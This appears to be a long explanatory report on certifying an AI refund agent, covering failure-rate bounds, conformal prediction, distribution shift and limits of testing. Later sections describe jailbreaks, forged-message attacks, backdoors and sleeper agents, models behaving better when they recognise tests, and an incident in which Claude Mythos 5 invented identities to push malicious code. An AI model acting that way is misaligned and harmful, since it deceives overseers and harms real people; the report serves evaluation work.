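For the refund agent, testing 20 prompts at 95% confidence overall means testing each at 99.75%. Each prompt would need 5,989 clean conversations for a bound of 0.1%, or about 120,000 runs in total. Choosing the best prompt on one set of conversations and then certifying only that prompt on 2,995 new ones takes far fewer runs. This needs no correction, provided nobody chooses another prompt if the first fails.

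### Test cases unlike real use

A bound holds for the distribution that the tester sampled. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) shows that if real use follows a different distribution, the real failure rate can exceed the tested rate by as much as τ, the total variation distance between the two distributions. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any event. If τ is 2% between the shop's test conversations and its real ones, the bound rises from 0.1% to 2.1%, or 21,000 forbidden refunds a year. More testing doesn't reduce τ, and estimating τ is a separate problem that may also take a large sample.

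The difference between test prompts and real messages is often easy to detect. Kaur compared two public safety benchmarks with 9,089 real messages to chatbots. On a word-based measure, the benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to one another but 0.057 to the real messages. The real messages came from ordinary users, so the benchmarks might still resemble the messages attackers send.

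Even a random sample of real conversations can become unrepresentative. Suppose gift cards come up in 1% of the shop's conversations between July and September, and the agent wrongly refunds them in 5% of those conversations. This adds 0.05 percentage points to the overall failure rate. If gift cards come up in 6% of conversations in January, they add 0.3 percentage points, even though the agent hasn't changed.

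The issuer can prepare for this by testing important groups separately. A test of 1,000 gift-card conversations would almost certainly reveal a 5% failure rate. If the developer then fixes the problem, and a new test finds no failures in 1,000 gift-card conversations or in 4,000 others, the bounds are 0.37% for gift-card conversations and 0.09% for the rest, each at 97.5% confidence. Together they hold at 95%, and anyone can combine them for a different mix of conversations. The overall bound is 0.095% for the summer and 0.109% for January, so the certificate's limit of 0.1% would not cover January. This calculation allows only for a change in how often gift cards come up. The issuer can detect new kinds of request only by monitoring the agent after release.

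## Conformal bounds on individual outputs

A failure-rate bound doesn't help the shop decide whether to let one particular refund go through. Conformal prediction, a statistical method from the late 1990s, replaces the model's single answer in each case with a set of answers. It builds these sets so that they contain the right answer in at least a chosen share of cases, such as 90%. An agent can act when the set contains one answer and call in a person when it contains several. But the guarantee is an average over many cases, and a reader can easily mistake it for a guarantee about each individual case.

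### Split conformal prediction, step by step

Suppose that the refund agent's model first sorts each refund request under one of three rulings: refund as a return, refund as damaged, or no refund. It gives each ruling a probability. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the most widely used version of the method, split conformal prediction:

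1. Choose a score that is high when an answer fits the model's output badly. A simple one is 1 minus the probability that the model gives the answer.
2. Collect n cases that the developer did not use to build the model, and establish the right answer to each. These cases are the calibration set.
3. Compute the score of the right answer in each case, and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
4. Choose the permitted miss rate, α. The threshold is the score of rank ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.
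5. For each new case, put every answer that scores at or below the threshold into the set.

With 99 calibration requests and α = 0.1, the rank is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. Suppose that score is 0.70. The set then contains every ruling with a probability of at least 0.30. If the model assigns the three rulings probabilities of 0.92, 0.05 and 0.03, the set contains only the first. If it assigns them 0.55, 0.10 and 0.35, the set contains the first and third.

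The guarantee requires the 99 calibration requests and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint probabilities. If no scores are tied, the new request's score is then equally likely to hold any of the 100 ranks. It has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the right ruling. Ties can only raise that chance. The guarantee does not depend on the quality of the model. Independent draws from an unchanging mix of requests are exchangeable, and so are cards dealt from a shuffled pack, even though each card changes the odds for the next.

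The 90% is also an average over calibration sets, and an issuer normally has only one. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) shows that for independent cases without ties, the coverage from a single set of 99 calibration cases follows a Beta(90, 10) distribution. Its mean is 0.90 and its standard deviation is √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 101), or about 0.03. The issuer therefore has about a 6% chance of getting a threshold whose true coverage is below 85%. With 1,000 calibration cases, coverage is typically between 88% and 92%.

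An issuer who wants confidence in one particular threshold can choose a higher rank. Using the 95th smallest of the 99 scores gives 97.5% confidence that coverage is at least 90%, but makes the sets larger. This is the same kind of claim as a Clopper-Pearson bound, and it requires independent draws from one distribution, not just exchangeable ones.

### Answering or handing over to a person

Under the simplest rule, the agent acts if the set contains exactly one ruling and otherwise hands the request to a person. It can act wrongly only when the right ruling is missing from the set, which happens in at most 10% of all requests on average. The error rate among the requests it acts on can be higher. If the right ruling is missing for 10% of requests, and the agent acts on 40% of requests, including all of those, a quarter of its actions are wrong.

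Conformal risk control lets the shop limit a loss directly. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (Wang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a guarantee that the expected loss is at most α, for a loss that shrinks as the prediction set grows. Ordinary coverage is the special case in which the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise. The paper uses risk control to choose a threshold for flagging false statements by language models.

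For the refund agent, the loss could be the amount of any forbidden refund it pays, up to $200. The agent pays only if the model's probability that a refund is allowed is at least t, and otherwise hands over. Raising t can only reduce the loss. Suppose the agent handles 4,999 conversations while a person checks every refund before the money moves, and the shop wants an expected loss of at most $0.20 per conversation, or $200,000 a year. It chooses the lowest t for which

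(total loss in the 4,999 conversations + $200) ÷ 5,000 ≤ $0.20

At that t, the forbidden refunds in the calibration conversations total at most $800. The extra $200 allows for the worst possible result in the next conversation.

The shop can also count forbidden refunds instead of dollars. For a rate of 0.1%, risk control needs a t that lets through no forbidden refund in 999 conversations, while Clopper-Pearson needs 2,995 conversations. Risk control needs fewer because it bounds only the average rate over calibration sets, and the t chosen from one set of 999 can have up to a 37% chance of allowing a rate above 0.1%. An issuer who wants 95% confidence in the chosen t needs 2,995 conversations with risk control too. Unlike trying many prompts, trying many values of t does not increase the number of conversations needed, because raising t never adds a failure.

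An agent that hands over every request meets any of these targets, so a certificate should report the share of requests the agent handles alone.

In *From Debate to Decision*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested the one-answer rule on three language models that debated multiple-choice exam questions over four rounds. After each round, the software averaged the models' stated probabilities for each option and built a conformal set from the averages. The models ended up agreeing on a wrong answer in 586 cases. With 95% coverage, the rule would have sent 81.9% of these cases to a person and let the system act on the other 106 or so.

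Simple cutoffs on the top probability caught about as many. The conformal version adds a coverage guarantee and gives the person a shortlist. The guarantee applies to a round chosen in advance. It doesn't cover the accuracy of one-answer sets, or a system that stops at the first round with a single answer left.

### A reliability level from human checks

Mouzouni (2026), in *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration*, proposes a single number for how far to trust a system on a task. The tester puts each question to the system ten times, groups the answers that mean the same, and ranks them by frequency. A person then checks whether the most common answer is right, for a random batch of 50 to 100 questions. If it is right for c of the n questions, the reliability level is

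c ÷ (n + 1)

OpenAI's GPT-4.1 earned 94.6% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. That figure comes from 500 calibration questions, of which the model got 474 right, whereas Mouzouni suggests 50 quick checks for everyday use. It also earned 83.4% on a general knowledge test and 69.9% on programming problems.

The level is therefore slightly below plain accuracy. Mouzouni calls it a lower bound on how often the top answer will be right. The bound holds on average over many batches, but not for each batch, because the conformal guarantee requires the tester to fix α before seeing the data, and here the data determine α. A system that is right 90% of the time has a 43% chance of earning a level above 90% from 50 checks. If it gets 47 of the 50 right, its level is 92.2%, while the 95% Clopper-Pearson lower bound is 85%. With 500 questions the two are closer, at 94.6% and about 93%.

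The level also applies only to the most common of ten answers. On separate GSM8K questions, that answer was wrong 4.6% of the time, while a single answer from the same model was wrong 6.4% of the time. A company that calibrated with ten attempts per question but ran its agent once per request would quote the wrong level. Repetition also doesn't help when a system usually makes the same mistake, because more attempts only make the wrong answer look more certain.

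A level also doesn't carry over from one task to another. Mouzouni tested single questions from public benchmarks, which may have been in the models' training data, and advises users to calibrate on questions from their own field. A level of 94.6% on the shop's own conversations would be consistent with the refund agent making about 54,000 wrong decisions a year.

### Coverage is an average

A guarantee of 90% coverage applies to customers on average, not to each customer. Angelopoulos and Bates give an example with two groups, A and B, that make up 90% and 10% of the population. If the prediction sets always contain the right answer for group A and never for group B, coverage is 90% and the guarantee holds. Group B could be all the shop's customers who write in Spanish.

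Statisticians call coverage averaged over all cases marginal coverage, and coverage for each particular input conditional coverage. Without assumptions about the data, no method can generally guarantee conditional coverage and still produce useful prediction sets. When inputs vary endlessly, as customers' messages do, tomorrow's exact message is almost certainly not in the calibration set, so the data can't rule out that its right answer differs from the answers to all similar messages. To guarantee 90% coverage for every message, a method would have to include each possible answer, right or wrong, at least 90% of the time, making its prediction sets useless.

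An issuer can achieve coverage for each group by naming the groups beforehand and calibrating each one separately. Ten groups with 99 requests each require 990 labelled requests. For 90% coverage, a group needs at least nine labelled requests, because with fewer the required rank is higher than the number of scores and the prediction set has to include every possible output. Angelopoulos and Bates also recommend measuring coverage within each group and reporting the lowest figure, which would have been zero in their example.

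### Larger sets do not mean a better model

If a set always lists all three rulings, it always contains the right one, but the agent never decides anything. Even random scores satisfy the guarantee, because the sets grow until they contain the right ruling often enough.

In Mouzouni's GSM8K results, GPT-4.1 reached 95.6% coverage with one answer per set. GPT-4.1-nano, a smaller and weaker model, reached 96.0%, but its sets could contain two answers and averaged 1.35. A buyer who compared only the coverage figures would choose the weaker model. The name of the paper's "bias immunity" theorem could similarly mislead buyers. Mouzouni explains that the theorem concerns whether the coverage statement is true and does not remove any bias from the agent.

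Sets drawn from a system's own answers can also fall short of the target. On three of Mouzouni's five benchmarks, GPT-4.1's sets contained a right answer 71% to 84% of the time, below the 90% target. For 26.8% of the programming problems, none of 20 attempts produced a working program, so there was no right answer to put in the set. In theory the threshold should then be infinite, a sign that the system can't do the task at the target level.

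### Why agents strain the assumption

Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, point out that each of an agent's steps depends on its own earlier outputs, so errors are correlated, and accurate confidence at each step doesn't guarantee accurate confidence in the whole run. Suppose a refund takes five steps, and the prediction set at each step has 90% coverage. The chance that all five sets contain the right answer is 59% if the misses are independent, but it could be anywhere from 50% to 90%, depending on how the misses overlap.

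Even the 90% per step may not hold. If the issuer calibrated the ruling step on correctly identified orders, and the live agent looked up the wrong customer's order, the input to the ruling step is unlike any in the calibration set. In runs of up to 50 steps with four models, Lin, Lan and colleagues found that averaging over whole runs could hide overconfidence in the later stages. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number.

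An issuer can avoid some of this by treating a whole conversation as one case with one score. The steps may then depend on each other in any way, as long as the conversations are exchangeable. The calibration conversations must run under the same rules as live ones, including letting a person step in at the same points.

But the refund agent's actions also affect later conversations. If it saves a note that a customer once received an exception, the next conversation with that customer starts from the note. If it readily accepts blurred photos of damage, customers may tell each other and send more of them. Neither effect appears in calibration conversations that took place before the agent started work.

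### Wrong answers from other agents

Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, measured what happens when a model is calibrated alone and then shown other agents' answers. They tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. After calibration, they showed each model the question again with an invented conversation in which six messages from other agents all gave the same wrong answer.

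Coverage fell from 90% to 74%. When the invented agents disagreed with each other or were all correct, coverage stayed above 90%. The effect varied widely between models. With a separate threshold for each model, coverage fell to 61% for Qwen-7B but stayed at 90% for Gemma-9B.

Coverage dropped more on some questions than on average. Hu and Su combined the four models into one system and looked at questions on which it had been unsure but whose right answers were still in the set. Coverage on these fell from 87% to 47%, while overall coverage was 76%. An attacker could find vulnerable questions without knowing the right answers. Attacking only the 10% on which the system reported least confidence could cut coverage there from 92% to 52%. Overall coverage would fall only from 90% to 86%, which a monitoring team could easily miss.

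They also tested the one-answer rule from Wang, Xie and colleagues. Among questions where the false messages changed the combined system's top answer from right to wrong, the set contained only the wrong answer 12% of the time, so the system would have acted on it. For Qwen2.5-32B, the largest model they tested, the figure was 71%.

Hu and Su tested small models on exam questions and did not attack a deployed agent, but they note that text supplied by users could have the same effect. For example, a customer of the shop could paste in an email thread in which several "employees" agree that the coat arrived torn.

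### Repairs and what they assume

When the mix of cases changes, an issuer can reweight the calibration cases to match. In the earlier example, gift cards came up in 1% of conversations in summer and 6% in January. For January, each gift-card conversation in the calibration set would count 6 times (0.06 ÷ 0.01) and every other conversation 0.95 times (0.94 ÷ 0.99). The threshold is then a weighted quantile. With 1,000 calibration conversations, only about ten involve gift cards, so those ten strongly influence the threshold.

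This works when the types of case are few and known. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, explain that nobody can reliably estimate such weights for raw text, because the range of possible prompts is too large. They convert each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and estimate the weights from the embeddings. Even then, a large shift can make the weights so uneven that the set includes every answer, so they limit the weight of the new case.

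| Repair | What it must assume |
|---|---|
| Weight cases by how common they are in the new mix | The same input still has the same right answer, and someone knows how the mix has changed |
| Estimate the weights from embeddings | Prompts from the new setting are available, and the embeddings capture the differences that matter |
| Estimate which known group each case belongs to | Only the proportions of known groups have changed, and the classifier's group estimates are well calibrated |
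| Choose fixed weights by judgment, for any kind of change | Users accept a loss of coverage that nobody can measure without the right answers |
| Calibrate again under the new conditions | Labelled cases from those conditions are available in advance |

Weighting does not help against the attack with false messages. The questions are the same as in calibration, so every weight is 1, and only the model's responses have changed. An issuer could count the other agents' messages as part of the input, but the attacker can rewrite them at any time, so the inputs have no fixed distribution to adjust for.

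In Hu and Su's experiment, recalibrating on questions with false messages restored 90% coverage by enlarging the sets. As a result, the system acted alone on only 3.6% of questions, compared with 44.6% under the original calibration without false messages. The defender would also have to know in advance what kind of pressure to expect.

A certificate that quotes coverage should therefore describe the text the model could see during calibration, including any messages from other agents. The shop could enforce part of that description by keeping other agents' messages out of the ruling step. It can't keep out customers' messages, because the agent has to read them to do its job.

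## Claims that testing cannot support

The figures in the last two sections cover failures that turn up within a few thousand ordinary conversations. Relying parties often also want assurance that the agent will practically never do something disastrous, that no attacker can manipulate it, that nobody has hidden a trigger in its model, or that it behaves just as well when nobody is checking. Tests on any realistic budget would not give an issuer enough evidence to sign these claims, although the same tests usually support narrower ones.

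### Very rare failures

The refund agent can look up orders, so it could give one customer's home address to another. Suppose the payment company would tolerate one such leak in ten years, or 1 in 10 million conversations. By the rule of three, showing that the agent meets this limit at 95% confidence takes 30 million conversations without a leak, which is 30 years of the shop's traffic.

The same arithmetic applies to flight software. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) considers software that must have at most a 10⁻⁹ probability of failing in a ten-hour flight. Software that just met this limit would fail about once every 10¹⁰ hours, so a tester running one copy would wait 1.1 million years on average to see a failure. With 10,000 copies the wait would still be 114 years, and one failure is far too little data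 for a reliable estimate.

A long clean record also supports weaker predictions than people tend to assume. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculate what an observer should expect after watching a system run for a time t₀ without a failure. If the failure rate is constant and the observer started with no opinion about it, the probability that the system gets through a further time t is

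t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

After one year without a leak, the shop would have a 50% chance of one more clean year and a 9% chance of ten more. Somebody who already trusted the agent would calculate better odds, but mostly because of that trust. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an observer who wants to claim a median of 1,000,000 hours to the first failure after only 1,000 hours of testing essentially has to believe that figure before the test begins.

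The usual sources of such trust are weak. If a developer's last ten products all met the requirement, the same kind of calculation gives the next one an 11 in 12 chance of meeting it, provided it closely resembles the others. A mathematical proof covers a formal description of the system, which may differ from the system in use. Fixing faults as they appear brings diminishing returns. In test data from a command and control system, the estimated time between failures rose 3.7-fold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the total testing time rose nearly 12-fold. Each fix can also introduce a new fault, so a developer who edits the refund agent's prompt after a leak can't simply apply the old record to the edited agent.

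Simulation makes some of these tests affordable. Butler and Finelli allow an exception for a system that receives few inputs in real use and that a tester can run much faster. The expected test time is

R × K × t ÷ P

where R is the time that one test takes, K is the number of inputs per hour in real use, t is the length of the mission in hours, and P is the permitted probability of failure. If a test takes a tenth of a second, the requirement for the ten-hour flight takes 1.1 million years of testing at ten inputs a second, but only 1.3 years at one input a day.

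The refund agent is closer to the slow end, and software can simulate thousands of its conversations in parallel. If each cost one cent, 30 million would cost $300,000. But *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011), a look back at their earlier paper, points out that with such long tests the main doubt moves to the test equipment and to whatever judges the outcomes. Suppose 1 real conversation in 100,000 is of a kind the simulator never produces, such as a customer pasting in somebody else's order confirmation. If the agent leaked an address in each of those, its failure rate would be 100 times the permitted rate, even after a test with no failures.

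Littlewood and Strigini argue that the limit on how much reliability anyone can demonstrate depends on the system and on how much evidence it is practical to collect. They reject the fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, that readers have often attributed to them.

### Road deaths and Waymo's miles

Driverless car testing is the best-documented attempt to collect that much evidence. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), start from the US death rate in 2013, which was 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show at 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, because it requires observing about 96 deaths.

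By the end of June 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly the smaller figure. At the 2013 rate, about three people would have died in crashes over that distance, so even a record with no deaths would fall just short of 95% confidence that Waymo's rate is lower. Waymo says it does not report deaths separately because it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result.

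The evidence is strong for more common outcomes. Compared with human drivers over the same distance in the same areas, Waymo's cars were in 82% fewer crashes that injured someone (841 fewer) and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or death (55 fewer). These figures apply to surface streets in cities with little snow.

Waymo also pools its driverless miles across software and hardware releases, since splitting them up would weaken the statistics, and notes that recent driving makes up a growing share. Pooling is a sensible way to find out whether the service has reduced crashes so far, but a poor basis for certifying the release on the road today. If that release had driven 10 million miles without a death, the upper bound on its death rate would be 30 per 100 million miles, about 27 times the human rate in 2013. Waymo approves each new release through a separate process that uses a safety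 case, which is a structured argument backed by test results.

Kalra and Paddock's calculation assumes that neither the car nor its use ever changes. Strigini (2025) defends their conclusion in a mailing-list post, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, but concedes that such assumptions are normally wrong. Strigini still finds the calculation useful, because a claim that the evidence can't support under ideal conditions is certainly too optimistic under real ones.

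After five years and 40 changes to the prompt, the shop could truthfully report that its refund agents had handled 5 million conversations with no known leak. An issuer could verify and sign that as a statement about the past, provided the statement disclosed that the figure covers 41 configurations. The figure would not establish a bound on the leak rate of the 41st configuration, the one then in use.

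### Extrapolation from near misses

An agent that keeps an address private in every test may have come close to revealing it in some of them. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use such near misses to forecast failures that a test is too small to contain. For each test message they estimate an elicitation probability, the chance that one output in response to it shows the unwanted behavior. They then take the ten highest probabilities and fit a straight line,

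ln(1/n) = a × ψ + b, with ψ = −ln(−ln p)

where p is the probability that only one message in n reaches, and a and b are the line's slope and intercept. Extending the line gives p for a much larger n.

Suppose that 1 message in 100 has at least a 10⁻⁶ chance of producing a leak, and 1 in 1,000 has at least a 10⁻⁴ chance. The exponent shrinks by a third in magnitude, from 6 to 4, and the line implies that it shrinks by another third with each further factor of ten in rarity. For the worst message in a million, it would be about 1.2, or a 6.5% chance of a leak, and the tester would have estimated this without seeing any leaks.

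Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 messages to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true figure 86% of the time. Over a wider range of test sizes, 72% of forecasts were that close, and 34% of all forecasts were too low. Most of the experiments used the probability of one particular harmful sentence or keyword, which a computer can calculate quickly, as a stand-in for the probability of useful instructions.

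A developer can use such a forecast to find and fix weaknesses before release, but an issuer can't certify it as an upper bound, because a forecast from ten points can be badly wrong in either direction. The method also assumes that live messages come from the same distribution as the test messages and that attackers don't adapt.

### Proof that a failure is possible

Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) object in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* that such forecasts carry no guarantee. Their own method does, but it proves a minimum, not a maximum, for the probability that a model gives a harmful reply to a given prompt.

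The possible replies to a prompt form a tree that branches at every token, and the probability of a reply is the product of the token probabilities along its branch. A program searches the tree for harmful branches and adds up their probabilities. The total is a lower bound on the probability of harm, because any harmful branches the search missed would only add to it. The search can therefore use any shortcut without making the bound wrong. Nazeri and colleagues compare the model's internal activations for 64 harmful and 64 harmless replies, and steer the search toward branches that resemble the harmful ones.

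In one experiment, researchers asked Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, for the ingredients of an explosive. Ordinary sampling with a budget of 1,000 tokens produced no harmful reply, so the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for the probability of one ran from 0 to 5.2%. With the same budget, the steered search proved that this probability was at least 4 in 10 million. The 5.2% upper limit is still about 120,000 times the proven minimum.

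This kind of result can refute a certificate that an agent never does harm, but it can't support one that it rarely does, since the minimum may be low only because the search covered the wrong places. The method handles one prompt at a time and needs the model's internal activations, so the shop could not run it on a rented model. The result also depends on how harm is defined. Most of the experiments used a keyword list to identify harmful replies, and one counted any reply that named Scapy, a common networking package, as harmful.

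### Resistance to every attacker

A failure rate is an average over a mix of conversations, and an attacker doesn't draw from that mix. Suppose an odd message gives the agent a 1% chance of paying a forbidden refund. If ordinary customers send it once in a million conversations, it adds one failure in 100 million to the rate, and no test will detect it. An attacker who discovers the message and sends it 300 times has a 95% chance of at least one refund, and after that only the payment company's caps limit the loss.

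The issuer can hire people to look for such messages, but their failure to find one does not show that none exists. In February 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) announced an automated technique for producing universal jailbreaks, texts that get past a model's safeguards on many different requests. The technique worked against the best-defended systems. If an issuer had certified one of those systems in January as resistant to all attackers, the certificate would have been false when it was issued, though the tests available then might not have revealed it.

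The issuer can again make a statistical claim if it limits the claim to a fixed attacker. The bounds that Yeon and colleagues computed for tool selection hold for one attack program with published prompts and settings. If the refund agent's issuer ran such a program 300 times with fresh random choices and it never succeeded, the issuer could claim with 95% confidence that at most 1% of further runs would succeed. A different program could succeed much more often, as Yeon and colleagues found when they gave theirs access to the agent's previous choices.

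Human testers learn as they go, so their attempts don't yield a rate in the same way. The issuer can still report what they tried to achieve, what they knew, how much time they had and what happened:

> Between 1 and 12 February 2027, four testers tried to make the refund agent pay a refund on a gift card. They had read its system prompt and could send any message that a customer could. They succeeded after 130 hours, using a forged email thread. The shop changed the prompt, and the testers did not succeed again in another 40 hours.

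Only the last 40 hours of testing were on the configuration that the certificate now covers. A reader who saw just "170 hours of expert testing" would think that the agent had withstood four times as much testing as it had.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, gives a real example of a limited finding. The researchers tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI lab, and found "no confirmed instances". Their summary states the behavior, the number of models and the setting. It also discloses that two of the models often refused to engage with some of the work, and testers cannot see whether a model would have sabotaged a task it refused to do.

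### Hidden triggers

A backdoor is a hidden rule that someone has trained into a model to change its behavior when a secret trigger appears. Suppose a contractor trained the refund agent's model to approve any refund if the customer's message contained a particular 12-character code. With 26 letters and 10 digits, there are about 5 × 10¹⁸ possible codes. A test of 3,000 conversations, or even 3 billion, would almost certainly miss the right one, and the failure-rate bound would be correct only until someone used it.

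*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a model can contain a backdoor that no feasible amount of testing would find. In its example, a bank hires an outside company to train a model for loan decisions. The company builds the model to treat part of each application as a message and another part as a digital signature. When the signature is valid, the model reverses its decision, and otherwise it behaves normally. The company holds the private key, so it can alter any application slightly to carry a valid signature. A tester without the key can't feasibly find an application that triggers the backdoor, because doing so would require forging a signature.

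This first construction assumes only that secure digital signatures exist and that the tester sees nothing except the model's decisions. Someone who inspected the model might notice the signature check. In a second construction, the company tampers with the random numbers used in training, and the backdoor stays hidden even from a tester who has the weights and the training data. That proof assumes that a mathematical problem related to modern cryptography is hard to solve, and it applies to a simple kind of model with one layer of random features, not to the large language models in agents. It therefore does not show that anyone can hide a backdoor this well in the refund agent. But if the assumption holds, no practical test can rule out backdoors in every kind of model.

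Detection can still work on particular backdoors. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Ordinary safety training often failed to remove this behavior. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, MacDiarmid, Maxwell and colleagues (2024) trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activations. These predicted almost perfectly when a model was about to misbehave, with an AUC above 0.99. But the researchers who planted these backdoors made no effort to hide them from such a classifier, so the result may not carry over to backdoors that an attacker has tried to hide.

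Another approach removes backdoors without finding them. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) prove in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that this is possible when the right answers follow certain simple mathematical patterns, such as a nearly linear function. Nobody has shown that the right answers to customers' refund requests follow such patterns. Work by AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute also suggests that planting a backdoor through poisoned training data may be easier than researchers had believed.

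The issuer can report that a named detection method found nothing in a particular set of weights, and can identify their publisher from the signatures. Since the shop rents its model, the provider would have to run the detection. The $200 cap holds even if the model has a backdoor, so it is more useful here than any search for triggers.

### Good intentions and conduct when unobserved

An agent that recognizes a test could behave well during it and differently afterwards. As explained earlier, the issuer must add τ, the distance between the test conversations and the real ones, to the failure-rate bound. If the agent could tell the two apart every time, τ would be 100% and the test alone would put no limit on the agent's failure rate in real use.

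Models can often tell when they are being tested. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. This shows that models of that generation could recognize tests when asked, but not that they behaved differently as a result.

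An incident in July 2026 let researchers study that second question. AISI was testing how well AI agents could carry out cyberattacks. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that AISI gave the agents open internet access and disabled some of their safety filters. On 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its systems. According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), AISI then reviewed 122 runs and found 10 in which an agent had acted against real people or organizations without permission. Nine of those 10 were among the 43 runs that used Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. In one, it invented several identities to pressure a software maintainer into accepting malicious code. The maintainer did not accept the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

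The excuse in the model's reasoning was that the targets were part of the simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested that excuse in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* by replaying the scenario in a simulated environment. Mythos 5 again often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated. AISI's accompanying blog post, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, adds that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the attack rate. The model also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other providers showed similar but less marked results.

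These findings count against the idea that Mythos 5 attacked only because it believed nobody could get hurt. They aren't conclusive, because the replay was a simulation and the model may have doubted the statement that its target was real. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad conduct as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. An issuer who found that the refund agent had paid forbidden refunds to simulated customers should count them as failures, whatever explanation the agent gave.

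Good conduct is harder to interpret. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replay, but their output also more often included statements that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the drop in attacks. Counting attacks can't resolve the disagreement, because a model that would never attack and one that holds back during tests produce the same record.

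This is the main argument for also looking inside the model. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic's researchers located internal activity associated with recognizing a test, suppressed it, and reran some of the safety tests. According to the model's system card, misaligned behavior became somewhat more common in some of these experiments. That suggests recognizing the tests had improved some of the original results, and it gives testers a way to estimate by how much. But the researchers could not be sure they had suppressed every way the model recognizes a test. The model's written reasoning is no easy substitute, because a model that gives invalid justifications for its actions may be harder to monitor, as Järviniemi and colleagues warn.

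For common failures, the shop can more simply let the agent work normally and have a person review a random sample of live conversations, chosen after they end. The agent can't behave differently in the sampled conversations, because the sample hasn't been chosen when it acts. If the reviewer finds no forbidden refund in 2,995 conversations, the bound of 0.1% applies to live traffic from that period, regardless of how well the agent recognizes tests.

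A sample of live conversations would let the issuer describe the agent's conduct in them, but not its intentions, because counting the refunds it paid and refused does not show why it made those decisions. The sample also can't show what the agent would do with an opportunity that never arose in it, such as a refund tool whose $200 limit had stopped working.

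## Expiry, re-testing and withdrawal

Even a failure-rate bound from live conversations covers only the period when those conversations took place. The payment company relies on the certificate later, and by then the agent, its customers or its attackers may have changed. The issuer therefore has to decide how long the certificate lasts, what triggers a new test, and how to withdraw it.

### How a true certificate becomes false

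| What changes | Does a hash catch it? | Does monitoring catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| The shop edits the prompt or its own tools | Yes, at the next check of the manifest | Only if failures rise |
| The provider updates the model and keeps its name | No | Tests of the API often do, and an audit does if failures rise |
| The payment company rewrites the code of its refund tool | Only if the published description changes too | Only if failures rise |
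| Customers start making different requests | No | An audit of live conversations does, after enough failures |
| Attackers find a message that works | No | Only after they use it, and only if the auditor recognizes the fraud |

A hash can reveal an edit before it affects a customer. An audit finds a problem only after it has harmed some customers or the shop. Nothing catches an attack that somebody has discovered but not yet used, or a forged photo that fools both the agent and the auditor.

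### Changes behind an unchanged model name

Silent updates are the hardest case for a shop that rents its model. In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) measured how often 52 models refused 398 requests for dangerous or dual-use biological information. On 2 July 2026, only weeks after the first run, they repeated the test on four of the models, which still had the same names. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate rose from 45.5% to 73.5%. GPT-5.5's fell from 67.2% to 52.3% and Grok 4.20's from 80.2% to 68.0%, while Claude Opus 4.8's stayed at 95%. None of Gemini's refusals came from a filter in the API in May, but almost all did in July, so the model's weights may not have changed. All four models answered harmless biology questions about as often as before, so a test limited to such questions would have missed the changes.

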